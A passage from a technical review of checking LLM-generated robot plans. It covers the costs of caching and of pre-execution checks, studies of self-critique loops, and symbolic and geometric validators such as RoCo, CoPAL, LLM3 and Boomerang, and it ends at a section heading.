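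A planner that adds each round's history to the end of its prompt is well suited to caching. We assume that reused tokens cost a tenth of the normal price and that the provider caches only prompts of at least 1,024 tokens, the minimum that *Don't Break the Cache* lists for GPT-5.2. The first prompt in our example is slightly too short, but every later one is long enough. The 67,500 tokens then cost as much as 14,850 at the normal price, about the same as the 15 independent retries, whose prompts are all too short to cache. With the 4,096-token minimum listed for Gemini 2.5 Pro, caching would start much later, and the 67,500 tokens would cost as much as about 29,700 at the normal price.

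With caching, shortening the history can also cost more than keeping all of it. When the planner drops the oldest round, the text after the base prompt changes and the provider has to process it again. Keeping only two rounds would cost about as much as 27,000 normal tokens, compared with 14,850 for keeping everything. With these numbers, the shorter history becomes cheaper only after 56 rounds.

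These calculations leave out charges for storing the text in a cache. Anthropic adds 25% to the price of tokens that it stores for five minutes and doubles the price of tokens that it stores for an hour. If a robot spent ten minutes on an action between calls, the five-minute cache would expire before the next call.

### When a check pays

A check before execution costs something every time, but saves something only when it catches an infeasible plan. Its value therefore depends on these quantities:

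- *p* is the chance that the plan is infeasible.
- *s* is the share of infeasible plans that the check catches. The rest are false positives, because a positive result here means that the check accepts the plan as feasible.
- *L* is the loss avoided by catching one, such as the robot time that a failed attempt would have wasted.
- *c* is the cost of running the check.
- *f* is the share of feasible plans that the check wrongly rejects. With acceptance as the positive result, this is the false-negative rate.
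- *R* is the cost of replanning.

Without the check, an infeasible plan leads to a failed attempt and then a new plan, so the expected cost is *p*(*L* + *R*). With the check, the expected cost is

*c* + *psR* + *p*(1 − *s*)(*L* + *R*) + (1 − *p*)*fR*.

The terms after *c* cover infeasible plans that the check catches, infeasible plans that it misses, and feasible plans that it rejects. The check pays when this total is lower than the cost without it, which simplifies to

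*psL* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*fR*.

Suppose that the robot wastes 60 seconds when it carries the apple to a closed fridge. A check takes 3 seconds, catches 70% of infeasible plans and rejects 10% of feasible ones, and replanning takes 10 seconds. If 30% of plans are infeasible, the check saves 0.3 × 0.7 × 60 = 12.6 seconds per plan on average and costs 3 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 10 = 3.7 seconds. If only 5% are infeasible, it saves 2.1 seconds and costs 3.95, so the robot would do better to skip it. Rearranging the rule gives the break-even point:

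*p* = (*c* + *fR*) / (*sL* + *fR*).

Here that is 4/43, or about 9.3%.

All the costs have to be in the same unit, so a minute of robot time needs a monetary value before it can be added to the cost of tokens. The values of *p*, *s* and *f* should come from the tasks the robot will do. A test designed to provoke errors, such as HEAL, would make *p* too high. A second check needs its own values, measured on plans that passed the first, because those plans contain fewer errors and the remaining ones may be harder to detect.

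The loss *L* should be an average over the errors that the check catches. If a plan's first action uses a skill the robot lacks, the robot fails immediately and loses little time, so catching that error saves less than catching the closed fridge at step 4. The rule also assumes the replacement plan works. If replanning often produces another infeasible plan, we need to compare the cost of the whole series of attempts, including the prompts, which grow with each attempt.

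Averages are a poor guide when damage is permanent. The rule treats one accident that loses 1,000 minutes as equal to 1,000 failures that lose a minute each, although a person would rarely accept them equally. A separate limit on how often such an accident may happen is better. If one plan in 200 would break something and the check catches 90% of those plans, one in 2,000 will still cause damage. If that is too many, the engineer needs a better check or a safer robot, even if the present check takes little time.

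### Falling model prices and the cost of robot time

The lowest price of reaching a given benchmark score with a language model falls about 13-fold a year, according to an estimate by Roodman and Bye (2026) for the research group Epoch AI. Their estimate, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, is based on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games. For example, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025, and 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later.

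The price of a given level of performance falls about 75-fold a year when that level is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower overall estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year. Both estimates are for a fixed score, so a team that always switches to the newest and strongest model may not see its bill fall. Roodman and Bye also warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what people pay for AI in practice.

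There seems to be no comparable price series for robot time or physics simulation. The nearest evidence is on running time. In Wan and colleagues' 14 systems, the parts that used language models took up 70.2% of it on average. Carrying out the actions took 49.4% in RoCo, the system for teams of robot arms, and 38.1% in DaDu-E. These figures come from computers running the planning and control software, so they do not establish what an hour with a physical robot costs. A real arm also needs space, maintenance and often a person to reset the scene after a failure.

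The robot may have to wait for each call, and a cheaper model does not necessarily make the task faster. Wan and colleagues found that replacing GPT-4 with a small local model shortened individual calls but lengthened the whole task, because the weaker model made worse plans and needed more steps.

Suppose that robot time is worth one cent per second, or $36 an hour. The 3-second check then costs 3 cents in waiting time plus 4 cents in tokens, ignoring the tokens used in replanning. The check pays for itself if more than 18.6% of plans are infeasible. After a 13-fold fall in the token price, this threshold drops to 10.0%. Even with free tokens it would be 9.3%, because the robot would still lose time waiting for the check and replacing good plans that the check rejected.

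Cheaper tokens therefore favour using more model calls to save robot steps or slow simulator queries, as long as the calls are quick. But the savings can also pay for a stronger planner, which leaves fewer errors for a check to catch. In Li and colleagues' BEHAVIOR tests, 47 of GPT-4o's 100 plans stopped before the end, compared with 9 of o1-preview's. At the lower token price, a check for only this kind of error would save well over its cost with GPT-4o, but slightly less than its cost with o1-preview.

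## Asking the model to check its own plan

Self-critique is the easiest check to add, because it needs no simulator, training data or robot time, but two studies of it seem to contradict each other. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) found that self-critique made GPT-4 worse at three of four kinds of problem. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) found that it made Gemini 1.5 Pro perform almost as well as a system that used a perfect checker. Much of the difference comes from what the prompts asked the models to do.

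### The critique loop

Both studies used roughly the same procedure:

1. The planner receives the problem and writes a plan.
2. A separate prompt gives the model the problem and the plan, and asks whether the plan is valid.
3. If the model accepts the plan, the loop stops and returns it.
4. If the model rejects the plan, the program adds the plan and the critique to the planner's prompt, and the planner tries again.
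5. After a set number of rounds, the loop stops and returns the latest plan.

In the kitchen, the first critique might be that the fridge is closed at step 4. The planner inserts "open the fridge" before that step, and the second critique is that the gripper is holding the apple. In the third plan, the robot opens the fridge before fetching the apple, and the model accepts it. This takes six calls, two per round.

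The model can make three kinds of error when it checks a plan. If it accepts an infeasible plan, the loop ends and the robot fails. If it rejects a feasible plan, the planner has to write another, which may be worse. It can also reject an infeasible plan for the wrong reason, and the planner then changes a step that was fine.

### GPT-4 as its own critic

In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati ran this loop with GPT-4 on 100 Blocksworld problems. GPT-4 solved 40 with a single attempt at each problem and 55 with self-critique. When the validator VAL replaced the critic, it solved 88. VAL is a sound verifier, meaning it never accepts a plan that is invalid under the rules in its domain file.

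Self-critique took 3.48 rounds per problem on average, with two calls to the model in each round. Planning with the validator, VAL, took 4.18 rounds with one call in each. Using VAL therefore required about four calls per problem instead of seven, and the model solved 33 more problems with it.

GPT-4 approved 92 of its 100 final plans, but 38 of those 92 were invalid. A robot that carried out the approved plans would fail on about two in five, compared with three in five without a check. Valmeekam and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 84%, because GPT-4 approved 38 of the 45 invalid final plans. This rate overstates how often GPT-4 accepts a bad plan, because the loop stops at the first approval and most of the bad plans GPT-4 rejected were never counted as final plans.

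Stechly and colleagues extended the experiment to four kinds of problem, with 100 examples of each. In the Game of 24, the model combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it colours the points of a network so that no two connected points match. The other two are ordinary Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld, which is the same problem with misleading names, such as an action called "succumb". The table gives the percentage solved, with up to 15 rounds for each loop.

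| Problem | One attempt | Self-critique | Sound verifier, verdict only | Sound verifier, first error | Sound verifier, all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | – |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 34 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 83 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 6 |

In a separate test of its verdicts, GPT-4 rejected 95.8% of correct colourings and 97.1% of correct Mystery Blocksworld plans. A loop with such a critic discards nearly every correct answer and often runs until it reaches the limit. In graph colouring, GPT-4 accepted 6.5% of wrong answers and only 4.2% of correct ones, so an answer it approved was less likely to be correct than one it rejected.

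The Blocksworld verdicts were better, with 18.55% false positives and 15.48% false negatives, but GPT-4 rarely explained the errors correctly. Of 100 plans containing an action that was impossible at that point, it recognised 70 as invalid, but correctly named the faulty action and its unmet preconditions in only 8. It also judged 40 plans of this kind that it had written itself. It rejected 25 and explained none correctly.

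### Repeated sampling as a control

A loop gives the planner up to 15 attempts, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts and not from the criticism. To test this, Stechly and colleagues sent GPT-4 the original prompt repeatedly, with no history or feedback, until a sound verifier accepted an answer. This solved 68% of the Blocksworld problems with up to 15 attempts and 72% with up to 25. It also keeps the prompt from growing as it does in the loop.

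When the researchers instead took the most common of 15 answers, without a verifier, GPT-4 solved only 42% of the problems. Extra attempts were useful with a verifier because it could reliably pick out a correct plan.

In Stechly and colleagues' Blocksworld tests, the model solved 60% of problems when told only whether its plan was correct, and 87% when told the first error. They conclude that the amount of detail in the feedback makes little difference, which fits their other problems but not Blocksworld. The gap in the 2023 study was smaller, 74% against 86% on 50 problems. Listing every error brought no further improvement in either study. For a robot's planner, a correct message about the failed step therefore seems more useful than another attempt from scratch.

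### What the error rates predict

We can use the verifier's error rates to predict how well self-critique should have worked. As before, *p* is the chance that a plan is infeasible, *s* is the share of infeasible plans that the check catches, and *f* is the share of feasible plans that it wrongly rejects. If every round is independent, the critic accepts a plan with probability

*A* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) + *p*(1 − *s*).

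The loop then takes 1/*A* rounds on average, and the share of accepted plans that are feasible is (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)/*A*.

For GPT-4 on Blocksworld, 1 − *p* is 0.40, *f* is 0.1548 and 1 − *s* is 0.1855. This gives *A* = 0.338 + 0.111 = 0.449, so the loop should take 2.2 rounds and return a correct plan 75% of the time. In the experiment, it returned a correct plan 55% of the time.

One reason for the gap is that the rounds are not independent. If GPT-4 had a 40% chance on every attempt at every problem, 15 samples with a sound verifier would solve almost all the problems, but they solved only 68%. GPT-4 evidently can't solve some problems, and on those the loop can end only with a false positive or at the round limit. Suppose GPT-4 has a 59% chance per attempt on 68% of the problems and no chance on the rest. Its average success on one attempt is still 40%, but the predicted result of the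 loop drops from 75% to 59%.

GPT-4 was also a poorer judge of its own mistakes than you would expect from the overall error rate. Most of the invalid plans in the test were ones the researchers had damaged or generated at random. GPT-4 rejected all 100 random plans, but among the plans it had written itself, it accepted 17 of the 45 invalid ones and 53 of the 55 valid ones. Using these rates lowers the prediction to 53%, close to the observed 55%. The match is partly luck, because the division into solvable and unsolvable problems is crude. The published rates are uncertain too. Stechly and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 71.8% on these 500 Blocksworld plans, but their counts of 64 false positives and 24 false negatives give 82.4%.

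Poor explanations also limited the loop. Even perfect verdicts led to only 60% accuracy without an explanation. GPT-4's explanations were usually wrong, so 60% is a more realistic upper limit for its self-critique than the 87% reached when VAL named the first error.

Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step before its verdict did not solve the problem. On Blocksworld, false positives fell to 7.6%, but false negatives rose to 23.9%, and the loop solved 53% of problems. In the Game of 24, the same change raised the loop's success rate from 3% to 32%, still below the 38% reached with a sound verifier. Each verification also needed about 17 times as many output tokens.

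### Checking every precondition in writing

Bohnet and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a more specific procedure for judging a plan. Their critique prompt contains the PDDL domain file, the problem and the plan, and tells the model to do the following for each action:

1. Find the action's preconditions in the domain file.
2. Check whether the current state meets them.
3. Apply the action and write out the resulting state.

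The prompt instructs the model to go through every step and then state that the plan is correct, is wrong or misses the goal. At step 4 of the kitchen plan, the model would mark two preconditions as true and "the fridge is open" as false, so it would reject the plan.

One published example starts with blocks 5, 2, 1 and 4 stacked from top to bottom and block 3 on the table. The goal is to have block 3 on block 2 and block 2 on block 5, with block 1 still on block 4. The first plan involved picking up block 2 while block 3 was on top of it. The second involved lifting block 3 from under block 5. The third involved picking up block 1 from the table, although it had never left block 4. Each critique identified the action that would fail and the precondition that was false, which GPT-4 had rarely done.

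The planner's prompt contained 16 solved problems, and the loop allowed up to ten revisions. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with one critique per round. In the last column, a validator supplied the feedback.

| Problem | One attempt | Self-critique | Validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8 | 85.5 | 91.5 |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2 | 79.5 | 92.7 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3 | 35.2 | 37.3 |
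| Logistics (deliveries by truck and plane) | 60.7 | 93.2 | 95.0 |
| Logistics, harder | 18.9 | 32.8 | 38.8 |
| Mini-Grid (rooms and keys) | 57.7 | 75.2 | 79.8 |
| Mini-Grid, harder | 39.7 | 43.5 | 52.3 |

On the smaller Blocksworld problems, taking the majority verdict of five critiques raised the result to 89.3%, within the margin of error of the validator's 91.5%. The gap was wider on the larger Blocksworld problems and the harder Mini-Grid ones. False positives were the most common error, and false negatives were very rare.

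The method also raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o's from 42.8% to 64.2%. It did not help Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model, on Blocksworld.

#### Which parts of the prompt matter

Bohnet and colleagues then removed parts of the critique prompt one after another and tested each version on 1,000 Blocksworld problems with 3 to 7 blocks. The first attempt solved 55–57% of the problems in every version.

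| Critique prompt | Solved | LLM calls per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Eight worked examples, five votes | 84.6% | 14.0 |
| Eight worked examples, one vote | 79.7% | 6.3 |
| No worked examples | 79.5% | 6.1 |
| Domain file also removed | 74.4% | 5.8 |
| Three-step procedure also removed | 64.0% | 4.1 |
| "Verify each action" also removed | 57.5% | 3.4 |

The three-step procedure made the largest difference. Removing the domain file lowered the score by only about five points, perhaps because the model had learned the rules of Blocksworld in training. It would be less likely to have learned the rules of a particular robot. The last version still asked the model to reason step by step and allowed ten revisions, but it scored barely higher than a single attempt. This suggests that the improvement did not come from general instructions to think carefully or from extra attempts with a weak critic.

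*On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives a possible reason why writing out the state helps. The paper studies whether transformers, the networks behind LLMs, can learn to judge long plans from training on short ones. In some domains, an action always changes every fact listed in its effects. The network can then work out whether a fact is true by counting how often the plan has made it true and false. Counting fails if a robot may close a fridge that is already closed, because "open, close, close" and "close, close, open" contain the same actions but only the second leaves the fridge open.

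To tell whether the fridge is open, the network would have to find the last action that affected its door. Sarrof and colleagues prove that some domains of this kind fall outside the class of problems on which they expect transformers to generalise to longer plans. Their analysis concerns a network that judges a plan directly. If the model writes out each state as part of its critique, the problem is reduced, because it only has to check the most recent state.

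#### What the extra calls buy

With one vote per round, the loop used 6.3 calls per problem instead of 1 and raised the share of problems solved by 23.5 percentage points over the first attempt. That is about 23 extra calls for each additional problem solved. Using five votes instead of one added 7.7 calls per problem and raised the share solved by another 4.9 points, or about 157 extra calls for each additional problem solved. The votes can run in parallel, so the additional votes add little delay.

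The critiques are also long, because the model writes out the preconditions and state for every action. The weakest prompt used only 3.4 calls because its critic approved plans sooner, including bad ones, so fewer calls are not necessarily better.

### How far the two studies conflict

On Blocksworld, self-critique helped both GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, by 15 and 36 points respectively with one vote, and neither did better than a validator. Bohnet and colleagues tested only planning problems, so their results do not contradict the collapse in GPT-4's graph colouring performance. The results conflict on how much a model can improve its plans, and on Mystery Blocksworld, where self-critique reduced GPT-4's score from 4% to 0% but raised Gemini's from 22.3% to 35.2%.

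Bohnet and colleagues also tried Stechly and colleagues' critique prompts on Gemini 1.5 Pro, giving the planner one solved example instead of 16:

| Problem description | Critique prompt | One attempt | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Verdict in a fixed format | 18.5% | 19.2% |
| English | Step-by-step reasoning first | 20.3% | 29.7% |
| PDDL | Verdict in a fixed format | 40.3% | 47.3% |
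| PDDL | Step-by-step reasoning first | 39.2% | 65.0% |

With PDDL and the fixed-format prompt, Gemini started from the same 40% as GPT-4 and gained only 7 points, so a better model cannot fully explain the later success. Using PDDL and asking for reasoning both helped. The jump from 65.0% to 85.5% came with the 16 examples and the precondition procedure, but the experiment changed both at once, so it does not show how much each contributed.

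The model mattered to some extent, because step-by-step reasoning helped Gemini's self-critique loop but not GPT-4's. GPT-4's failure in 2023 and 2024 is weak evidence about how a newer model would do with a detailed prompt. But Gemini's prompt also included a complete and correct description of the state, which a household robot may lack.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) examines a critic that does not have such a description. The study tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each on 40 solvable tasks from five planning domains. The agents used ReAct and could request the current state at any time. In one setup, a second call to the same model had to approve each action before it ran. An impossible action ended the attempt.

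Impossible actions ended 67% of the attempts without the critic and 66% with it. Token use was 1.8 times as high with the critic, and its objections used up so many turns that 15.0% of attempts ran out of their budget, compared with 0.6% without it. The critic read the same history as the agent and could not request the current state. Because the agent requested the state before only 6.7% of its actions, the critic usually had to infer it from that history, much as the agent had.

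Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also had the model critique its own complete plans. This used about five times as many tokens as a single request, and they found no clear gain. But they told the critic to look only for wrong names and formatting errors, so this part of the study does not test whether a model can check preconditions.

### Inverse actions and temporal logic

Lee and colleagues' InversePrompt is another attempt to make a critique more systematic. It has the model check each action by undoing it. The model writes the state after the action, chooses the opposite action, applies it and compares the result with the original state. In one example, a robot in room 1 tries to pick up a ball in room 2. The model writes a state in which the robot is holding the ball in room 2. Dropping the ball puts it back where it was, but leaves the robot in room 2 instead of room 1. This difference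 shows that the robot was in the wrong room to pick up the ball.

Lee and colleagues compared this with a plain self-critique and a validator built from fixed rules. They used ball-moving, Blocksworld and cooking tasks, with 120 cases for each model. These are the average success rates:

| Model | No check | Plain self-critique | Rule-based validator | InversePrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 54% | 61% | 70% | 78% |
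| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 59% | 72% | 89% | 89% |

Each setting had only 20 cases, so one plan changes its result by five percentage points. A model can also have a high success rate and still judge its plans poorly. On three-block Blocksworld, GPT-4o-mini with InversePrompt solved 90% of the cases but judged only 35% of its plans correctly. It must have rejected at least 11 of its 18 correct plans, and in a real system each of those rejections could lead to an unnecessary round.

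Undoing an action works as a check for picking up and putting down, or stacking and unstacking. The cooking tasks only required the robot to distribute ingredients among pots. Slicing a tomato or cracking an egg has no obvious opposite, so a household robot would need another check for such actions.

*VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) first translates the instruction into linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must happen at some point or at all times. A language model then checks each action in the plan alongside its neighbours, and can move it, remove it or add a missing step. The researchers found that a window of five actions worked best.

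The test used plans for 71 household instructions. With Claude as the checker, the average number of order errors per plan fell from 16.48 to 9.47. Without the temporal logic, the average was 9.80, so nearly all of the improvement came from the language model. One reason may be that the formulas can contain little information about order. In the paper's tea-making example, the formula requires the robot to heat water, add tea and serve it, each at some point, so a plan that served the tea first would also satisfy it.

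The choice of model also mattered. With the small Llama 3.2 1B as the checker, the full method left 15.12 order errors. Even with Claude, the number of missing actions fell only from 10.28 to 10.17. Grigorev and colleagues scored the plans against reference plans and did not run them. If a plan leaves out an early action, every later action moves up one place and can count as an order error. The scores therefore measure how closely the plans resemble the references, but not how many of the plans a robot could carry out.

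### Separate judges and reasoning models

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a model that writes an unsafe plan may also justify it when asked for a critique. Using a different model as the judge may help. In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025) tested four judges, including the reasoning models o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on 100 recorded household tasks. The judge marked unnecessary, contradictory or missing actions, and a planner revised the sequence.

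In a single pass, o4-mini found 80% of the errors, and 93% of its objections were justified. DeepSeek-R1 found 68%, and all of its objections were justified. A set of fixed rules found only 22%. With repeated rounds, Gemini 2.5 did best overall when it served as both judge and planner, finding 89% of the errors with 99% of its objections justified. The paper's summary lists up to 90% of errors found and up to 100% of objections justified, but no pair of models achieved both. When o4-mini found 90% of the errors, only 80% of its objections were justified.

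For 96.5% of the sequences, the judge stopped flagging errors within three rounds, though those sequences could still contain errors it had missed. Many of the original errors were unnecessary actions, such as picking up a remote control during a cooking task. The results are encouraging for using judges to clean up recorded plans. But the original sequences came from people controlling a simulated robot, so the results don't show whether a model is less likely to flag its own mistakes.

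Newer models can also write the input for a formal checking program. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) had models translate each plan into a formal description, which a program then checked. GPT-5 reached 95.89% accuracy, compared with about 52% for GPT-4o. The check produced no verdict in 34.61% of cases with GPT-4o's translations and 6.87% with GPT-5's. Even a program that works correctly can approve a description that doesn't fully match the original plan, as happened with some of GPT-5's descriptions.

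No one seems to have tested Bohnet and colleagues' critique prompt on the strongest models of late 2026. The closest recent result comes from Lu and colleagues' cooking tasks, where GPT-5.4 achieved a modest reduction in blocked steps. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues excluded reasoning models from their study because these models already do some of this checking before they answer. A separate critique may therefore repeat checks that the planner has just made. An engineer could find out whether the extra call is worthwhile by comparing it with giving the planner the same number of extra tokens for its first answer.

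## Testing a plan in a validator or simulator before acting

A language model checking its own plan must infer from the text what will be true after each step, and it often gets this wrong. A separate program can compute the result of each step instead. In Stechly and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 solved far more Blocksworld problems with a validator's error messages than with its own criticism. These programs range from a simple comparison of facts to a physics simulation that needs a three-dimensional copy of the room, and they differ greatly in what they can detect and how long they take.

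### What each checker computes

Suppose the planner has corrected the kitchen plan so that the robot opens the fridge before fetching the apple. In the new plan, the apple is on the back shelf, behind a carton of milk.

A symbolic validator such as VAL checks the complete plan against the rules and facts in the PDDL files. The new plan passes because those files contain no distances. A symbolic simulator applies the same rules one action at a time and returns the new state after each, so the planner can use the result to choose the next action.

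The geometric checks start with inverse kinematics, which finds joint angles that would put the gripper at a given position and orientation. If no such angles exist, the back shelf is out of reach. If they exist, a collision checker places a geometric model of the arm at those angles and tests whether it overlaps with the shelf, the milk or the robot itself.

These two calculations cover only single arm positions. The arm may fit at the back shelf but be unable to get there past the milk. A motion planner looks for a complete path, often by sampling random arm positions and connecting those that the arm can move between without a collision. It can reject a feasible plan if it runs out of time before finding a path.

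A physics engine also computes forces and contacts. It can predict that the apple will push the milk over when the robot lets go.

| Checker | What it adds | Cost of one query |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic validator | Unmet preconditions and unmet goals in a complete plan | Very small |
| Step-by-step symbolic simulator | The state after each action | Very small, but the planner may need an LLM call for every action |
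| Inverse kinematics and collision check | Targets out of reach and arm positions that overlap with objects | Small |
| Motion planner | Movements with no clear path | Often seconds, sometimes minutes |
| Physics engine | Objects that slip, fall or tip over | Often seconds, plus the work of building the scene |

### RoCo's five checks

RoCo, the system for teams of robot arms, runs several of these checks in a row. Mandi, Jain and Song (2023), in *RoCo*, gave each robot its own GPT-4 model, with a prompt describing what that robot could reach and observe. Before each move, the models exchange messages until one of them writes a joint plan with one subtask per robot. A program then checks the plan in this order:

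1. The text has the right format and contains the required keywords.
2. Each action respects the rules of the task and the limits of the robot.
3. Inverse kinematics finds joint angles for each arm's target.
4. The arms do not collide with anything at those angles.
5. If the plan includes a path, every point along it is reachable and free of collisions, and the points are evenly spaced.

If a check fails, the program adds the reason to every robot's prompt and the models start another round of messages. After a set number of failed attempts, the robots skip that turn. A plan that passes goes to a motion planner, which computes the movements of all the arms together.

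Part of this order is unavoidable, since a collision check needs the joint angles from step 3. It also saves time. Suppose that check 1 costs *c*₁ and rejects a share *r*₁ of plans, that check 2 costs *c*₂ and rejects a share *r*₂, and that their verdicts are independent. Running check 1 first costs *c*₁ + (1 − *r*₁)*c*₂ on average. This is the cheaper order if

*c*₁/*r*₁ < *c*₂/*r*₂.

A validator that takes a hundredth of a second should run before a ten-second motion planner, even if it rejects far fewer plans. In *Lang2Manip* (2025), which combined a language model with a motion planner, two of 20 trials contained symbolic errors such as missing arguments or actions in an inconsistent order. A fast check could catch many such errors before any motion planning.

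Mandi and colleagues tested how much the feedback helped on six simulated tasks, with 20 runs each. In the version without feedback, the program still discarded plans that failed a check but did not give the models the reason. These runs could last twice as many rounds, to make up for the lost attempts.

| Task | Success without reasons | Success with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Pack groceries | 35% | 44% |
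| Arrange a cabinet | 70% | 75% |
| Sweep the floor | 95% | 95% |
| Make a sandwich | 35% | 80% |
| Sort cubes | 53% | 93% |
| Move a rope | 45% | 65% |

The comparison measures the benefit of the reasons but not of the checks themselves, because both versions had the checks. The gains on the sandwich and cube tasks are large, but with only 20 runs per task, the other gains are small enough to be due to chance.

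The feedback also took many model calls. When packing groceries, the models needed an average of 3.5 attempts per round, and every robot had to contribute at least one message to each attempt. Two robots therefore needed at least seven calls on average before anything moved. A single GPT-4 planner with full information and the same feedback did slightly better across the six tasks, at 81% compared with 75%, so the benefit of the checks does not depend on the robots' models talking to each other.

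### Returning failures to the planner

*CoPAL* (Joublin, Ceravola and colleagues, 2023) divides errors into those that fixed rules can repair and those that need a new plan from the language model. If an action puts an object into a closed container, for example, a rule has the robot free a hand if necessary, open the container, put the object in and close the container again. This would repair the original apple plan without calling the language model. If an object is out of reach or something is in the way, the system sends the language model a message with the failed command, the reason and a suggestion.

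Joublin and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot bartender that made ten kinds of cocktail. Only 5.7% of GPT-4's first plans were executable. The rules alone raised this to 34.8%. When GPT-4 also replanned, given the reason for each failure, every plan became executable within the limit of five replans. The suggestions added little. Each new plan took two GPT-4 calls, about 31 seconds in total, while the rules were 10 to 100 times faster, so using both was quicker than using GPT-4 for every repair. About 13% of the executable plans still made the wrong drink, usually because an ingredient was missing or did not belong.

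#### Collision and reach messages

A motion planner normally returns only a path or a failure, so the language model gets little information it can use to correct its plan. *LLM3* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) added separate tests of reach and collision, so that the model received one of three messages: the target position collides with a particular object, it has no inverse-kinematics solution, or it is feasible. The task was to pack boxes into a basket, and GPT-4 Turbo chose both the actions and the exact coordinates of each box.

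Across five setups, with ten attempts each, and two ways of replanning, feedback messages raised the average success rate from 57% to 79%. They reduced the number of LLM calls in all ten comparisons, but the number of motion-planner queries in only six. In one setup, queries rose from 16 to 50 per attempt while success rose from 30% to 80%. The program stops testing a plan at its first impossible action, so a plan that fails immediately uses few queries. Without feedback, this setup used only 16 queries over 14.6 LLM calls, so most plans must have failed at or near the first action tested.

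Wang and colleagues also fixed the sequence of actions and compared ways of choosing where to put four boxes:

| Source of coordinates | Rounds | Motion-planner queries |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 109.6 | 663.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 10.8 | 70.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo with failure messages | 7.9 | 53.2 |

Most of the reduction in queries came from the model's first guesses about where there was room, and the messages saved another quarter of the queries. The model replaced about 593 queries with 11 LLM calls, so it saved time as long as one call was faster than about 55 motion-planner queries. It was worse at identifying the cause of a failure. When the last box did not fit, it sometimes kept moving that box instead of the earlier ones that had taken up the space.

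#### Turning a collision into a fact

Siburian, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded Vision-Language Interpreter for Long-Horizon Bimanual Task and Motion Planning*, used failed movements to correct the symbolic description of the task. Their language model writes the objects, initial state and goal in PDDL. A conventional planning program then finds the actions, and a motion planner tests them. In one example, arm A could not pick up a knife because it would have hit arm B, which was holding a cucumber in place. The system reported the failed action, the arm responsible and the parts that collided. The language model can then add a fact such as "arm A cannot reach the knife in its holder", and the planning program must find another plan, for instance by swapping the arms' roles.

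On five cooking tasks for two arms, the average success rate was 45% without these corrections and about 77% with up to three of them. Average planning time ranged from 6 to 32 seconds across the tasks. The hardest task, in which one arm had to clear an obstacle and find somewhere to put it, succeeded 40% of the time. The model sometimes confused a condition with its opposite, such as treating something unreachable as reachable, which turned a correct failure report into a wrong fact.

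Systems can also use geometry earlier. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* describes planners that sample grasps, positions and paths during the symbolic search, so they can find out that the arm cannot carry out a plan before they finish making it.

### Checking one action or the whole plan

A planner can test each action as it chooses it, or write a complete plan and test that. In the Blocksworld experiment by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, Boomerang, which tests complete plans, solved 78% of the problems, while ReAct, which tests each action, solved 52% and made more than twice as many LLM calls.

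Boomerang's world model runs each plan from the start and stops at the first invalid action. It reuses the results of earlier queries, so repeating the beginning of an old plan requires no new queries. The next prompt includes the error message and the states the plan reached. Boomerang made only about two new queries per plan on average, because many plans shared their first actions with earlier ones or failed quickly.

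#### Dead ends

ReAct continues from the state its last action produced, so it has to undo a mistake one action at a time. In one problem, the goal required a red block at the bottom of a stack. ReAct picked up the block, could not slide it under the others, put it down and picked it up again, in an endless loop. Its prompt contained all the failed attempts, but it seemed to give most weight to the latest ones.

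Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tried letting the model return to any earlier state. In their example it always chose the most recent one, so it behaved just like ReAct. Sending the model back to the start whenever it began to loop helped somewhat, but this method still did worse than Boomerang on a sample of 100 problems. Boomerang's advantage therefore came from more than returning to the start. A model may learn more easily from a short list of complete plans and their errors than from a long record of single actions.

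Both versions of Tree of Interaction solved even fewer problems than ReAct. Their language model did not receive the history, so it could not use information from one branch of the search in another.

#### The limit of 20 queries

Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved 63% of the Blocksworld problems within the experiment's limit of 20 world-model queries. The gap between Boomerang and Fast Downward was much wider in two other domains. Boomerang solved 82% of delivery problems, compared with 5% for Fast Downward, and 89% of problems in which a robot moves balls between rooms, compared with 13% for Fast Downward.

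These results depend heavily on the limit. The conventional planner needed at least 82 queries on average for the delivery problems and 112 for the ball problems. With a fast symbolic world model, the limit serves no practical purpose, but if each query ran a motion planner for a second, 112 queries would take nearly two minutes. The exact size of its lead in Blocksworld is also unclear, because an appendix to the paper gives its success rate as 85%.

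#### Lazy search

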